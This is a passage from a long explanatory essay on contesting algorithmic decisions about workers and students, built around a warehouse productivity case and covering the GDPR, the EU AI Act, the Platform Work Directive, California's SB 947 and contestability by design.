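# The right to contest algorithmic decisions at work and in school

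## What it means to contest a decision made with AI

Employers use software to set schedules, time tasks, rank staff and draft disciplinary warnings. Schools and universities use it to grade essays and to estimate whether a student or a chatbot wrote a piece of work. A person usually makes the final decision, at least formally, as when a supervisor signs the warning or a teacher enters the grade. Contesting such a decision means arguing that it is wrong and having someone with the power to change it consider the argument.

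In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker is packing boxes at the end of a conveyor belt when the belt jams for three hours. The software that counts items per hour has no record of the jam, so it flags the worker as unproductive and drafts a written warning. The draft goes to the supervisor, who tried to get the belt fixed and knows why the count was low. The supervisor approves the warning anyway and, when the worker asks why, answers that "the AI says so".

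The worker now has a warning on file, and a second or third might lead to dismissal. This could have been prevented without better software, because the supervisor already knew the one fact that mattered. The arrangement provided no way for that fact to affect the decision.

### Two people who could have objected

The worker in this story is the affected person, meaning the worker, applicant or student the decision is about. The supervisor is the reviewer, meaning the supervisor, teacher or official whose job is to check what the software produces, before or after it takes effect. Either could have objected, but a firm that protects one of them does not automatically protect the other.

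Suppose the warehouse gives every worker ten days to appeal. A worker appeals, and a personnel officer opens the file, finds a low count and a supervisor's approval, and calls the supervisor to ask about it. If the firm tracks how often supervisors reject the software's warnings and holds frequent rejections against them, the supervisor has a good reason to stand by the approval. The file still doesn't mention the jam after the appeal.

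If the firm had no appeals but let supervisors reject any warning without giving a reason, this worker would probably be fine. But a worker on the night shift, whose supervisor was at the other end of the building when the belt stopped, would get the warning and have nobody to tell. Reviewers who are free to overrule the software can also do so to the person's disadvantage. A supervisor could issue a warning where the software found nothing wrong, or a teacher could fail a student whose essay had passed an AI detector (software that estimates whether AI wrote a text). The worker or student would then want to appeal against the reviewer's own judgement.

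### The four steps of an objection

Even a correct objection succeeds only if the person learns that AI played a part in the decision, has grounds to object, gets a hearing from someone with authority, and gets the decision changed.

People may have trouble learning about the software used in decisions about them. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, which presents a survey of about 1,400 European workers by a federation of service unions and a German foundation, put the share of workers "left in the dark" at one in three. This is a rough figure, since it comes from a union and a modest sample. Employers may say nothing, or publish a general policy that no worker could connect with a particular warning. California's 2026 law on dismissal by software requires notice in firing and discipline cases, but legislators removed a broader duty to notify, according to ITPro's *California bans firing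 by 'robo boss'*. A school may not know about a tool that a teacher bought privately, so it can't tell students about it. Altavena (2026), in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help*, described a high school English teacher who spent her own money on detection tools. Reviewers may not know about the AI either. In *Hand in Hand*, by Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), 24% of the American teachers surveyed said that AI had simply appeared inside an education tool they already used.

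Establishing grounds for a challenge is harder. Seven Houston teachers and their union went to court after a performance-scoring system led to the teachers losing their contracts, in a case that the University of Melbourne (2021) dates to 2014. They argued that they lacked the information to challenge the terminations meaningfully. The company behind the system treated its equations, source code and decision rules as trade secrets. Even someone with full access may not know what would count as an error. The University of Melbourne (2021) asks whether a person should be able to contest the data, the result when the program ran exactly as its makers intended, or the use of an algorithm at all. The warehouse worker would need the second or third of these, since the count was accurate and the fault lay in what it left out.

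Some systems make grounds for a challenge even scarcer by scoring people against one another. *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes workplace systems that rate workers by continually comparing them with their colleagues rather than by whether they did what the job required. A worker who broke no rule and followed every instruction can still come last, and then has no false statement to dispute.

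A person with good grounds for contesting a decision still needs someone to hear the challenge. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to set final grades when the pandemic kept students from sitting exams. Critics objected that students had no way to appeal their grades. Teachers' assessments replaced the algorithm's grades after street protests, but a single student with a wrong grade cannot count on that remedy. Perhaps more commonly, a channel for complaints exists but leads to someone who can only log the complaint, or to the same supervisor who approved the decision.

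The last step fails when the listener agrees and nothing happens, or when the change comes after the worker has already lost the job. It also fails if the firm withdraws one warning but leaves the software as it was, so that the next jam produces another warning. *Data Laws at Work* describes how drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola spent years in European courts and won access to data about their pay and dismissals, which most workers never get. According to the essay, the drivers still could not turn those victories into any systematic reduction in harm.

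An objection must pass every step to succeed, so the losses compound. If 70% of sound objections survived each of the four steps, only about 24% would survive them all (0.7⁴). If the employer told every worker about the software, so that no objection failed at the first step, the figure would rise only to 34%. The 70% is made up, and real steps surely differ in difficulty, but a reform that works perfectly at one step can still leave most sound objections to fail at the others.

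A reviewer, such as a supervisor, faces similar steps. The supervisor normally knows about the software, but may not understand it well enough to say why it is wrong, may have no one to report the fault to, and may not be allowed to change the result.

### Outputs, decisions and ways of responding to them

An AI output is a score, grade, flag, ranking or recommendation that software produces. It becomes a decision when a person, or the system itself, attaches a consequence to it. Outputs can far outnumber decisions. Turnitin, a company that sells detection software to schools, ran 33 million pieces of work from American higher education through its AI detector between October 2025 and April 2026. Its *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI* (2026) reports that 19.4% of them, or about 6.4 million, received an AI writing score above 80%. A high score is not an accusation, and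 some instructors permit AI anyway. But if a teacher treats any score above 80% as proof of cheating, the output has in effect become the decision, even if the university's rules call for the teacher's judgement.

Institutions offer affected people several things that resemble contesting a decision but fall short of it. One is an explanation, which gives reasons for the decision. A popular form is the counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the output: "with twelve more items an hour, the software would not have flagged you". This is useful to a worker who wants to avoid the next warning. It supports recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances or conduct to get a better decision next time. Recourse is based on the assumption that the decision was right. Telling the warehouse worker to pack faster is beside the point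 when the belt had stopped, though the explanation might help the worker discover that the software ignores stoppages, which would be grounds for contesting the decision.

In human review, a person examines an AI output or a resulting decision and can change it. This can happen without any objection, as when a supervisor checks every tenth warning, and the affected person may never learn of it. Contesting adds the affected person's own argument, which matters because a reviewer who looks only at what the software recorded will tend to miss whatever the software missed. The University of Melbourne notes that researchers in human-computer interaction go further and use "contesting" for a process in which people help to shape a decision while the system is still making it.

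On the reviewer's side, an override is a decision to depart from an AI output. Three terms describe how reviewers go wrong, or seem to:

- Deference is following an AI output because of its source, without weighing it against other evidence. The supervisor who answers "the AI says so" is deferring.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows that it is wrong. A teacher who has watched a student write an essay by hand, and still believes the detector, shows it.
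- Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. A supervisor who throws out every warning for a year because one was mistaken shows it.

A reviewer with no other evidence may do best to defer to a tool that is usually right. Deference is hard to spot from outside, since an approved warning looks the same whether the supervisor trusted the software, never read the draft, or disagreed and kept quiet to avoid trouble. A firm therefore learns very little about what its supervisors think from seeing them approve 99% of warnings.

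### How widely employers and schools use these systems

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. The best international figures on it come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

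These numbers are high partly because the OECD defined the term broadly. The definition includes programs that allocate shifts and programs that collect data on workers without processing it, and many of the tools involve no AI. Tools that evaluate workers are closest to the warehouse case, and their adoption varies much more by country, from 90% in the United States to 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, only 14% of managers reported tools that sanction poor performance, while 23% reported tools that reward good performance.

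Surveys of workers suggest more modest use than surveys of managers do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre collected representative data from every EU member state, and its *Data from the AIM-WORK survey* (2025) reported that ordinary workplaces increasingly use algorithms to coordinate work. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reported that 14% of EU workers are monitored by camera and 12% have employers who monitor their calls or emails, and that algorithmic management is less common than digital monitoring. The two kinds of survey don't necessarily conflict, because managers report whether their firm has a tool at all, and that tool may affect only some of its staff.

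Managers who use these tools mostly like them, and 60% told the OECD that their own decisions had improved. But 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. A worker who contests a decision would ask these same managers to review it and correct any mistake.

In a national survey between August and October 2026, 62% of American teachers said they used AI tools in their classrooms, up from 34% in 2023, according to Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026). The share who use AI for grading is less certain. Laird and colleagues found that 45% of teachers had used AI grading tools in the 2024–25 school year. However, *More than half of Georgia teachers now use artificial intelligence* (Williams, 2026) reported that in a state audit with more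 than 13,000 responses, teachers were more reluctant to use AI for grading than for any other task, and 62% said they never did. Internationally, the practice looks rarer. The OECD found that 36% of teachers on average had used AI in their work, and Euronews (2025) reported that 26% of teachers who use AI assess or mark with it, which would be under a tenth of all teachers. Differences in wording probably explain much of the spread, since "grading tools" could cover anything from a quiz marker to a chatbot that scores essays.

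University teachers grade with AI less often. *The AI Challenge* (Watson and Rainie, 2026) surveyed 1,057 American faculty members in late 2025, and 11% said they used generative AI to grade student work, though the sample was not scientific. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) covered 35 countries and found that 77% of faculty used AI in teaching. Of those users, only 6% used it to generate feedback on student work, while 19% used it to detect academic dishonesty.

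Detection is the more widespread use in schools, or at least the more established one. Laird and colleagues found that 43% of teachers regularly used AI detectors and another 27% had tried them. DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*, pointed out that detectors mistakenly flag human writing and fail to flag AI writing. In Watson and Rainie's sample of faculty, 31% used detectors and only 23% thought them very or somewhat effective. Three-quarters of British students who use AI told YouGov that they felt stressed about being wrongly flagged, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026).

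People who want to protect the ability to object disagree about where to start, and others doubt that more objections would be a good thing. Many legislators favour a legal right for the affected person to have a human review the decision. Some designers and computer scientists reply that this right does little unless engineers build the system from the beginning so that people can question and correct it. Critics from the labour movement and labour law regard individual human review as largely a formality, and want workers and students to have collective control over which systems an institution may use and how. Researchers who compare human judgement with statistical prediction challenge all three groups, warning that people who override an accurate algorithm often make the decision worse and that someone else suffers the consequences.

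## The view that a legal right to human review protects objection

A personnel officer who agrees to review a warning given to a worker often does so as a favour. Supporters of an individual right want the law to require this review, so that a court or regulator can step in when an employer or school refuses it. The idea is older than modern AI. A French law of 1978 forbade judges to base an assessment of someone's conduct on an automated profile, and the European Union included a broader version in its 1995 data protection directive.

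### Why supporters want an individual right

The American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban made this case in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They started from an old rule-of-law principle, that people may challenge decisions that seriously affect them, and asked whether it should still hold when software makes or contributes to the decision. They concluded that a right to contest has merit, even against private companies.

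The plainest reason for a right to human review is that it corrects mistakes. A worker at a jammed conveyor belt knows something that the software has no record of, and the employer can find out most easily by asking. Hearing a worker out before a dismissal also acknowledges them as a person with reasons of their own, and many people would want that hearing even if they expected to lose. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson made a democratic version of this argument from dignity in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), arguing that those who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A supervisor can imagine getting a warning, and may have had one, but a scoring program cannot be in that position.

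A duty to answer objections also makes institutions easier to hold to account, because a named person has to take responsibility for the reasons given. If forty workers appeal over the same conveyor belt, the firm learns about a fault it might never have looked for.

When Kaminski and Urban wrote, American proposals mostly favoured audits and impact assessments of whole systems rather than an individual right to contest decisions. Supporters of such a right don't object to audits, but an audit measures a tool's average performance. Suppose a tool is wrong about one warning in fifty, and a large employer issues 10,000 warnings a year. An auditor might well pass the tool, and 200 workers would still have a false warning on file and no way to contest it.

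Giving everyone a hearing would cost money, and employers and schools bought the software largely to save money. Kaminski and Urban therefore studied schemes in which private companies already handle disputes in bulk. Under the American Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and it may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Card companies have followed these rules for decades, so a large number of decisions doesn't by itself rule out a right to contest them.

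The rules on online copyright complaints protect the person objecting less than the rules on card payments do. A platform that receives a complaint generally takes the material down first, and the person who posted it then has to ask for it back. That person can challenge the removal but loses the video for at least ten working days, whereas a cardholder who disputes a charge keeps the money during the dispute. A dismissed worker who appeals is normally out of the job until the appeal is decided.

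### Huq's doubts

Aziz Huq, another American law professor, examined the same intuition in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found no general justification for such a right against the state. A person may well be less accurate than the machine. Many human decisions also give people little chance to take part or hear reasons, and officials' reasoning can be as opaque as software's. Huq accepted that algorithmic tools can shift power towards those who own them, but thought that putting a human at the end of the process would do little to reverse this.

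Huq suggested that the evidence tentatively supports a different right, the right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A tool is well calibrated if its scores match what happens. For example, about 80% of the workers it rates as 80% likely to miss a target should miss it. Huq would have this right also cover due process, privacy and equality.

Huq's point about accuracy is much stronger against a right to a human decision than against a right to contest. A right to a human decision requires a person to decide every case, including the many in which the person has nothing to add. Under a right to contest, the software decides first and a person steps in only when someone objects, which is more likely when the software has missed something.

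Calibration also doesn't solve the warehouse worker's problem. A productivity tool could be well calibrated across 5,000 workers and still be wrong about the few whose belt jammed. Huq could fairly reply that the firm should connect the software to the belt's stoppage log, which would help everyone, not just those who complain. But someone has to tell the firm that stoppages matter, and the worker is the obvious person to do it.

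### GDPR Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known right of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data since 2018. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal clearly qualifies, and failing a degree course very probably does, but moving a single shift probably does not.

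There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is rarely much use to employers, because European regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse it. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must provide at least three safeguards under Article 22(3):

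- the right to obtain human intervention
- the right to express one's point of view
- the right to contest the decision

These three rights are close to what Kaminski and Urban had in mind, but they apply only to decisions that no human took part in, so an employer can avoid them by adding a human. In the warehouse, the worker may have lost the right to contest the warning because the supervisor signed it, even though the supervisor never weighed it.

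In 2018 guidance, Europe's data protection authorities said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An employer who ignores the guidance can still argue in court that its review was sufficient, and the worker has to find out what the supervisor did, which is rarely written down.

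In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made the right to human review harder to avoid. The case involved SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, SCHUFA refused to tell the applicant which factors it had weighed and how heavily, claiming this was a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision and that it had only supplied a score.

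The Court held in case C-634/21 that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were worried that counting only the lender's step would leave a gap in protection, because the duty to explain would fall on the lender, which did not have the information SCHUFA held.

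The judges' reasoning about the bank could also apply to supervisors. If supervisors approve nearly every warning that the software drafts, then they too draw strongly on it, and Article 22 would cover those warnings even when a human signs them. This argument has a fair chance in court, but an employer that runs its own software holds both the score and the decision, so the gap that concerned the judges is smaller. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that supervisors defer to the software, since the warnings may have been correct.

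In February 2025, the Court ruled on explanations of automated decisions in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not suffice. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

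The judges linked this explanation to the right to contest, since people can hardly dispute a result they don't understand. They also suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, though it would only tell the warehouse worker what to do differently next time. An account of the principles applied would be more useful, because it should reveal that the software counts hours when the belt stood still as hours worked. The worker can demand either explanation only if Article 22 covers the decision, so the word "solely" also limits the right to an explanation.

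### The AI Act's rules for work and education

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes certain uses of AI as high-risk whether or not a person makes the final decision. At work, these uses include recruitment, promotion, dismissal, and monitoring and evaluating performance. In education, they include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

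Most of the Act's duties fall on organisations. Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that build the systems, which must design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Under Article 26, employers and schools that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell people if a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before starting to use such a system.

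Article 86 gives a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, it applies even when a supervisor has really weighed the score. But it does not oblige the employer to hear the worker's reply, let alone change the decision.

AI detectors are behind many accusations of cheating, but a school could argue that they are not high-risk when teachers use them on take-home essays. A detector doesn't evaluate what the student has learned, and an essay written at home over two weeks may not be a "test". A program that grades the same essay is almost certainly high-risk.

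These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment in its Digital Omnibus package. The EU adopted the amendment on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

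The delay clearly covers Articles 14 and 26. Whether it covers Article 86 is less clear, because that article is in a later chapter of the Act than the duties the Commission proposed to postpone. A worker could argue that the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. The employer would answer that the right concerns high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply yet. The employer's argument looks stronger, so it would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027.

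### Stronger rights for platform workers

Couriers, drivers and others who get their work through an app have much more specific rights under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. Its preamble describes the problem in terms close to the four steps of an objection: people often do not know the reasons for automated decisions, and cannot discuss them with a human contact, contest them or have them corrected. The rules on algorithmic management that concern personal data also protect the self-employed, which is how platforms often classify their workers.

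Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and give them the training and authority to override the systems' decisions. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. This protection is unusual because most laws on human review are written as if a reviewer with the power to disagree will use it, without accounting for pressure from the reviewer's employer.

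Article 11 sets out what happens when a worker objects, and it covers decisions that an automated system merely supported as well as those that it took:

- The worker can get an explanation without undue delay, and can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person.
- For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
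- The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly, or pay compensation if that is no longer possible.
- The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or abandoning it.

The last of these would not help the next warehouse worker whose belt jams, because the directive covers only organisations that use automated systems to organise work for customers through an app or website. It does not cover an ordinary employer that uses the same software.

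EU states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds states, so if a state is late, a courier there cannot normally enforce the new rights directly against a private platform and has to rely on the GDPR instead.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which organisations may make them. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, described this as a move away from a general ban.

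The new wording would keep the three existing conditions and the safeguards in Article 22(3), but it would make an important addition to the contract exception. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a worker can argue that automated dismissal is never necessary because managers have long dismissed people without it. The new wording would greatly weaken that argument.

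The Council of the European Union, where national governments sit, and the European Parliament must both agree to the proposal. An early Council draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the omission. Drafting continued for months, and the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, proposed amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR.

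The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* listed the main points, including an unchanged definition of personal data and easier handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests, but automated decisions were not on the list. This is only weak evidence that the Council left Article 22 unchanged, since a news summary of so many amendments would omit most of them.

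Parliament has yet to agree its own position. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs had proposed on data protection and online privacy. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report on the German news site netzpolitik.org, gave February 2027 as the expected date for Parliament's position. Negotiations with the Council can begin only then, so the existing Article 22 remains the law for now and the final wording is undecided.

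Workers could lose more from the changes to access requests than from any change to Article 22. The GDPR lets people obtain the data an organisation holds about them, and workers use this to gather evidence. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests as abusive if people made them for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer would surely try this against a worker preparing to challenge a dismissal. According to the netzpolitik.org report, the Council's version removes the right of access where a request is unfounded or excessive, and much will depend on who decides whether a request is either of these.

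Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's package would weaken the data protection rights of every worker in the EU. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, explained how this could also harm platform workers. Their directive would stay in force unchanged, but they and their representatives might lose other ways of getting the information they need to use it. Ponce Del Castillo works at the same union-backed institute, so the two assessments are not independent. The mechanism is still plausible, because workers who cannot get their data will often fail at the second step of an objection, even if they have a strong right to a hearing.

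Britain has already made a change similar to the Commission's. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 dropped the general restriction on solely automated decisions, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. It kept the rights to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. It also defined a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. A British worker whose supervisor signs off on a decision without reading it can therefore rely on the statute's wording, while a worker in the EU has only regulators' guidance and an argument based on SCHUFA.

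### California's SB 947

California took a different approach with Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. The governor had vetoed a broader bill by McNerney the year before. McNerney's office said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) that SB 947 would be the first such law in the United States.

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers dismissal and discipline, and an employer's duties depend on how heavily it relied on software. Relying solely on an automated system is unlawful. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the decision, and must also notify the employee and describe the employee's data on request. An employer that relies less on the system has none of these duties.

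The middle level is the law's main advance on Article 22. In Europe, an employer that adds a real human reviewer is no longer covered by Article 22, while in California the same employer still has duties if the software was the main basis for the decision. But the statute does not define "primarily", and employers will be tempted to describe the score as one factor among several. The law limits this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone bringing a case has shown that the employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

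The employer may not use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer can't corroborate it. Suitable evidence includes supervisors' evaluations, samples of work and interviews with witnesses. But corroboration can be easy, because the reviewer may instead use the data that produced the output. A reviewer could check a low productivity score against the low item count it came from, find that they match, and stop there.

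An earlier version of California's SB 947 was stricter than the final law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the bill in June required the reviewer to carry out an independent investigation. Workers could also get a copy of their last twelve months of data, along with the output, the names of the product and its vendor, and any impact assessment. The final law entitles employees only to a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data.

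The employer must give the employee the notice together with the decision, in plain language and as a separate document. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name a person to contact for more information. This covers the first step of an objection, learning that software was involved, but the statute does not cover the third because it contains no right to appeal. A clause in the June bill mentioned requirements on "notice and appeal", but the corresponding clause in the final law mentions only notice.

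A late change to SB 947 removed gig workers from the bill. The June version had covered independent contractors and "deactivation", the platforms' term for shutting a worker out of the app. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the successive drafts, shows "worker" becoming "employee" and "deactivation" disappearing from the summary of the law. The word remains in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently by oversight. California treats most app-based drivers as contractors, so they would have to prove that they are employees before they could use the law. Europe, by contrast, gives its most detailed rights to platform workers. SB 947 does not cover students, but it would protect a teacher whom a school district disciplines on the basis of a score.

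Under SB 947, the Labor Commissioner may investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief, and public prosecutors may sue. Earlier drafts required the Commissioner to enforce the law and let workers sue for damages themselves, but legislators removed both provisions. Another California statute lets employees sue for some labour penalties on the state's behalf, but it is unclear whether they could do so under SB 947.

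The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes a manager an hour and costs the firm $60, a firm that cared only about the penalty would save money by skipping checks unless it expected to be penalized for more than 12% of the checks it skipped. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which might change that calculation for a large employer. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for using these rights, complaining to the Commissioner or cooperating with an investigation.

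A union can waive the law in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. Separate state privacy rules on automated decisions also still apply to larger businesses.

The American example of a law with a right to appeal is Colorado's AI act of 2024. As first passed, it covered jobs and education, among other areas. It was to give people who received an adverse decision the reasons for it, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the act before it took effect and returned to the subject in 2026 with another bill, SB 26-189.

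### One dismissal under both laws

Suppose the warehouse worker now has three warnings, all from days when the belt jammed. In August 2027 the worker's productivity score falls below the firm's threshold, and the software recommends dismissal. The worker's position depends on what the manager does with the recommendation.

| What the manager did | California, SB 947 | EU, GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
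| Nothing, and the system sent the dismissal by itself | Unlawful | Unlawful unless an exception applies, and then the worker can contest it |
| Approved it without reading the file | Probably unlawful, because nobody corroborated it | Probably covered, since the approval was a token gesture |
| Compared the score with the item count, then approved it | Probably lawful, with notice and a description of data | Probably not covered, unless a court extends SCHUFA |
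| Found out about the jams and approved it anyway | Unlawful if the manager concluded that the score was misleading | Probably not covered |

A firm with a competent lawyer will aim for the third row, where the worker is in a weak position under both laws. The item count was in fact low, so it corroborates the score.

The Californian worker at least gets a notice and the name of someone to contact. A description of the data might only repeat that the count was low. A separate California law on warehouse quotas could be more useful. It entitles workers at large warehouses to 90 days of their own work-speed records, which should show three empty hours on each of the three days. The worker can send these records to the contact person and argue that the score was incomplete, but the contact person has no duty to reconsider.

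The worker's remaining option is to complain to the Labor Commissioner, who can order temporary relief while investigating but is free not to take the case. Most Californian employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. A firm barred from using the score could try dismissing the worker without mentioning it. The worker would then get no notice, and would have to show that software was involved before the burden of proof shifted.

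Article 22 gives the European worker no notice, and no right to contest the decision once a manager has properly considered the case. Under other parts of the GDPR, the worker can request the data, which the employer must normally provide within a month, and can have incomplete data completed by adding a statement (Article 16). The statement could record the jam, but nobody would have to change the decision because of it. The AI Act's right to an explanation will probably take effect four months too late to help. Ordinary employment law is likely to offer the best way to challenge the decision, because most EU countries require employers to justify dismissals, and a labour court can consider evidence about the conveyor belt whether or not software was involved.

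The fourth row is closest to the original story. Under SB 947 the firm must drop the score once its reviewer concludes that it is misleading, so what the supervisor knew about the belt could decide the case. But the supervisor would have to admit to signing despite having doubts. SB 947 protects a supervisor who cooperates with an official investigation, but it does not expressly protect one who rejects the software's recommendation at the start. The Platform Work Directive gives that protection to a platform's oversight staff.

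## The view that systems must be built to be contested

Many designers and computer scientists conclude that a right to contest is of little use unless the people who build a system also build in the means to challenge it. Suppose the dismissed warehouse worker writes to the contact person and argues that the productivity score was misleading. If the software kept no record of stoppages, and nobody can recalculate the score to exclude the hours lost to the jams, the worker has only their own account as evidence.

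Social media companies show what appeals are like without those means. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey of 519 platform users, 230 of whom had appealed a moderation decision. Some platforms had no review process, and many users who appealed could find no instructions or never got an answer.

### How the idea developed

The idea began with systems used by professionals. In 2017, Hirsch and colleagues worked on a system that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy. Therapists were both expert users of the system and the people being rated, and the designers worried that someone might treat a poor rating as a blunt verdict. They recommended testing the model to make it more accurate, showing therapists how it produced a rating and with what level of confidence, training the users, and monitoring the system for recurring faults. In *Shaping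 Our Tools*, Mulligan and colleagues applied similar principles to software that supports doctors' decisions, and argued that contestability would keep professionals more actively engaged with such software than existing rules do.

In 2019, Almada proposed an approach called "contestability by design". An appeal comes after the decision, when the harm may already have happened, so Almada wanted a representative sample of affected people to help design the system. Their involvement should reduce the number of decisions anyone needs to contest. If the warehouse's packers had helped design its system, one of them would probably have mentioned that the belt jams.

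Governments soon adopted the term "contestability" without settling what it meant. Australia made it one of eight principles in its AI ethics framework, and Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 public submissions that touched on it. Submitters agreed that contestability should protect individuals and envisaged processes much like those for contesting human decisions, but they disagreed about its nature. Most submissions came from companies and academics, so they provide little evidence of what affected people want.

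*Designing for Contestation* (2021) separated two aims that earlier work had tended to merge: helping expert users question a system, and helping affected people challenge its decisions. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink and colleagues (2022) wanted systems to stay open to challenge throughout their life, including from people affected only indirectly, and drew five system features and six development practices from the literature. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposed testing whether the person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. It added that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, and that the company behind the system should not choose which cases they hear.

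None of this settles what would prove a particular decision wrong. For years, the usual answer from computer scientists was a good explanation.

### What a counterfactual explanation can show

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, partly to help people contest decisions. Call a person's data x and the system's result f(x). The explanation comes from solving this problem:

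Find the x′ closest to x such that f(x′) gives the wanted result.

"Closest" requires a measure of distance, and someone has to decide, for example, whether one more year of experience is a bigger change than one more qualification. Different measures can yield different explanations of the same decision.

A simple AI detector might measure two features of an essay, how much its sentences vary in length and how many uncommon words it contains, and flag any essay that scores above 80%. A student's essay whose sentences vary by four words on average scores 86%. With the same vocabulary and a variation of six words, it would score 79%, and no smaller change would avoid the flag. The student therefore reads, "Vary your sentences and you would not be flagged."

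This is good advice for avoiding the next flag, but it can't help a teacher decide whether this one was wrong. The explanation depends only on the essay's features and the detector, so a student who had a chatbot write an essay with the same two measurements would get the same explanation.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) turned this complaint into a formal argument in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They define contestability as the counterpart of recourse. Someone contesting a decision starts from the presumption that it may be wrong and looks for evidence that could overturn it.

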